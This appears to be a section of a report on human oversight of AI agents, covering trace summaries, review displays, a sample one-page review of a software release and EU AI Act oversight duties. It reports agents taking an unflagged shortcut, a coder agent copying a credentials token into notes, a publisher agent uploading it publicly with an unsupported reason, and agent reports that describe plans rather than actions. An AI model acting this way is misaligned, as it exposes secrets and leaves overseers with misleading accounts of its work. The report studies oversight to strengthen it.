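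Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research organization Data & Society, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. (Passi is also an author of the interview study and of the paper with Mitchell, so the three are not fully independent.) They think an overseer needs:

- knowledge of what the system can and can't do
- observation of its steps as well as its output
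- control over what it may do
- the ability to intervene in time

In the systems observed, builders put most of their effort into ways to intervene, such as a pause button, which is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it.

In one test at the laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to stand in for the whole group instead of calculating an average for each fly and combining them. By chance, the result was close enough to the right answer to pass, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. A summary such as "compared the flies' average speeds" would have hidden the shortcut.

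Passi and Singh also describe a system whose five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read at 250 words per minute. For another task, the laboratory's lead researcher used a much quicker check: he or she plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs. The two lines should alternate when a fly walks, so if they don't, something has gone wrong. But this check can miss some mistakes, because the plot can still look normal when an indexing error has shifted every label by one video frame.

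### The case for supervising more with good summaries

The optimistic case for summaries is that, without them, few reviewers would read the full trace and most would see only the agent's closing message, which is a poor guide to what happened. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a model that read only the agent's report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the action log. The more an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble that plan instead of its actions. In Wu and colleagues' study, people were right in 65% of sessions with a graph, a large improvement over 30% with an ordinary chat display.

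A good display can also save time. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about long traces. They averaged 90 seconds per question and got 93% right with the paper's display, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing one. If reviewing consisted entirely of such questions, one person could cover about 1.6 times as many traces.

However, these questions asked about things such as how long a step took or which files the agent produced, and the participants had guidance on where to look. Someone looking for an unknown leak has no specific question to answer and doesn't know where to start. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues was closer to that situation, and in it the average time fell by only 5% and participants caught the same number of errors.

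How much a company gains also depends on what it does with the time saved. A reviewer who covers twice as many runs and catches the same share of dangerous actions will find twice as many of them. If the extra work halves that share, the reviewer finds no more than before but has signed off on twice as many runs. The studies support giving reviewers something better than an agent's own report, but they don't show that each reviewer can safely review many more agents.

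### One page for the software release

The following page is for a routine review of the release. Each number links to an event in the log.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The software is public (1,902). An access token is public too (1,871). The tester reported that all tests passed (1,850). |
| Actions that cannot be undone | The publisher uploaded the team's notes, including the token, to a public address (1,871). |
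| Access used | The coder opened the credentials file (212) and copied a token into the notes (640). The tester later read the notes (1,300). |
| Unexplained events | The publisher wrote that outside developers needed the notes. The log contains no request from them. |
| Not examined | Whether anyone has downloaded the notes or used the token. The log does not record blocked attempts. |
| Open first | 640 and 1,871, with the full text of the notes |

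The entry puts the outcome first because the specification, which focused most on the outcome, did best of the three displays compared. It also separates what the tester reported from what the log confirms. As the pizza order shows, the company should, where possible, check the outcome without relying on the agents' own record.

Irreversible actions are rare enough for a summary to list in full. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, 0.3% of the agents' tool calls matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. At that rate, a run with 2,000 tool calls would have about six. Those patterns don't cover uploads, so a company would have to add them, because deleting a public file later wouldn't remove copies that other people had already made.

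None of these studies tested a list of the access that agents used. The argument for including one is that reviewers need it to decide which token to cancel and to work out who else may have seen that token. They can also use it to check whether the agents stayed within their limits, which is part of what Passi and Singh mean by control.

The unexplained events serve the same purpose as the assumptions in the specification display. Participants praised those assumptions, and some used them to find errors. The agent's estimate of the youth price at the aquarium would belong among the unexplained events, because it was a guess that affected the answer. For the release, the entry includes the publisher's reason, labeled as a claim, and a note of what is missing from the log.

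Participants also wanted to know what the agent had failed to find. One preferred the specification because it showed these gaps, while the other two displays made the results look more certain than they were. In the third study, a participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. The page can't fix this, but it can list the questions that remain open.

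The last row is short because participants often skipped some screenshots when several supported the same point. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase people's reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Opening two events and reading one file is an easy check. Wu and colleagues similarly recommend linking each step to its exact input and output data.

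The page has no green check marks and doesn't recommend approval. The reviewer should record a decision before seeing anyone else's, including a model's. Nobody has tested this page, and its value depends on whether the summarizer identified the token as a secret. A company could test it by planting leaks in some runs but not others, then comparing the decisions of reviewers who had the page with those of reviewers who had only the agents' report.

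### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, overseers must be able to monitor a system for anomalies, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse what it does. They add that governance frameworks barely address whether people can realistically do this at each decision.

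These duties do not apply yet. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, set fixed delays for the high-risk rules. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to standalone systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into other products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight and automatic logging among the postponed duties.

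Under the AI literacy duty, which already applies, companies that provide or use AI systems must take measures to help their staff understand them. For people who review agents' work, training on automation bias would be a sensible part of this.

An agent team that publishes ordinary software would probably not count as high-risk. FEDIL's examples of standalone high-risk systems include credit scoring, critical infrastructure and employment screening. One task in Wu and colleagues' study was to screen applicants for a programming job, and half of the reviewers who had the graph still missed the agent's mistake.
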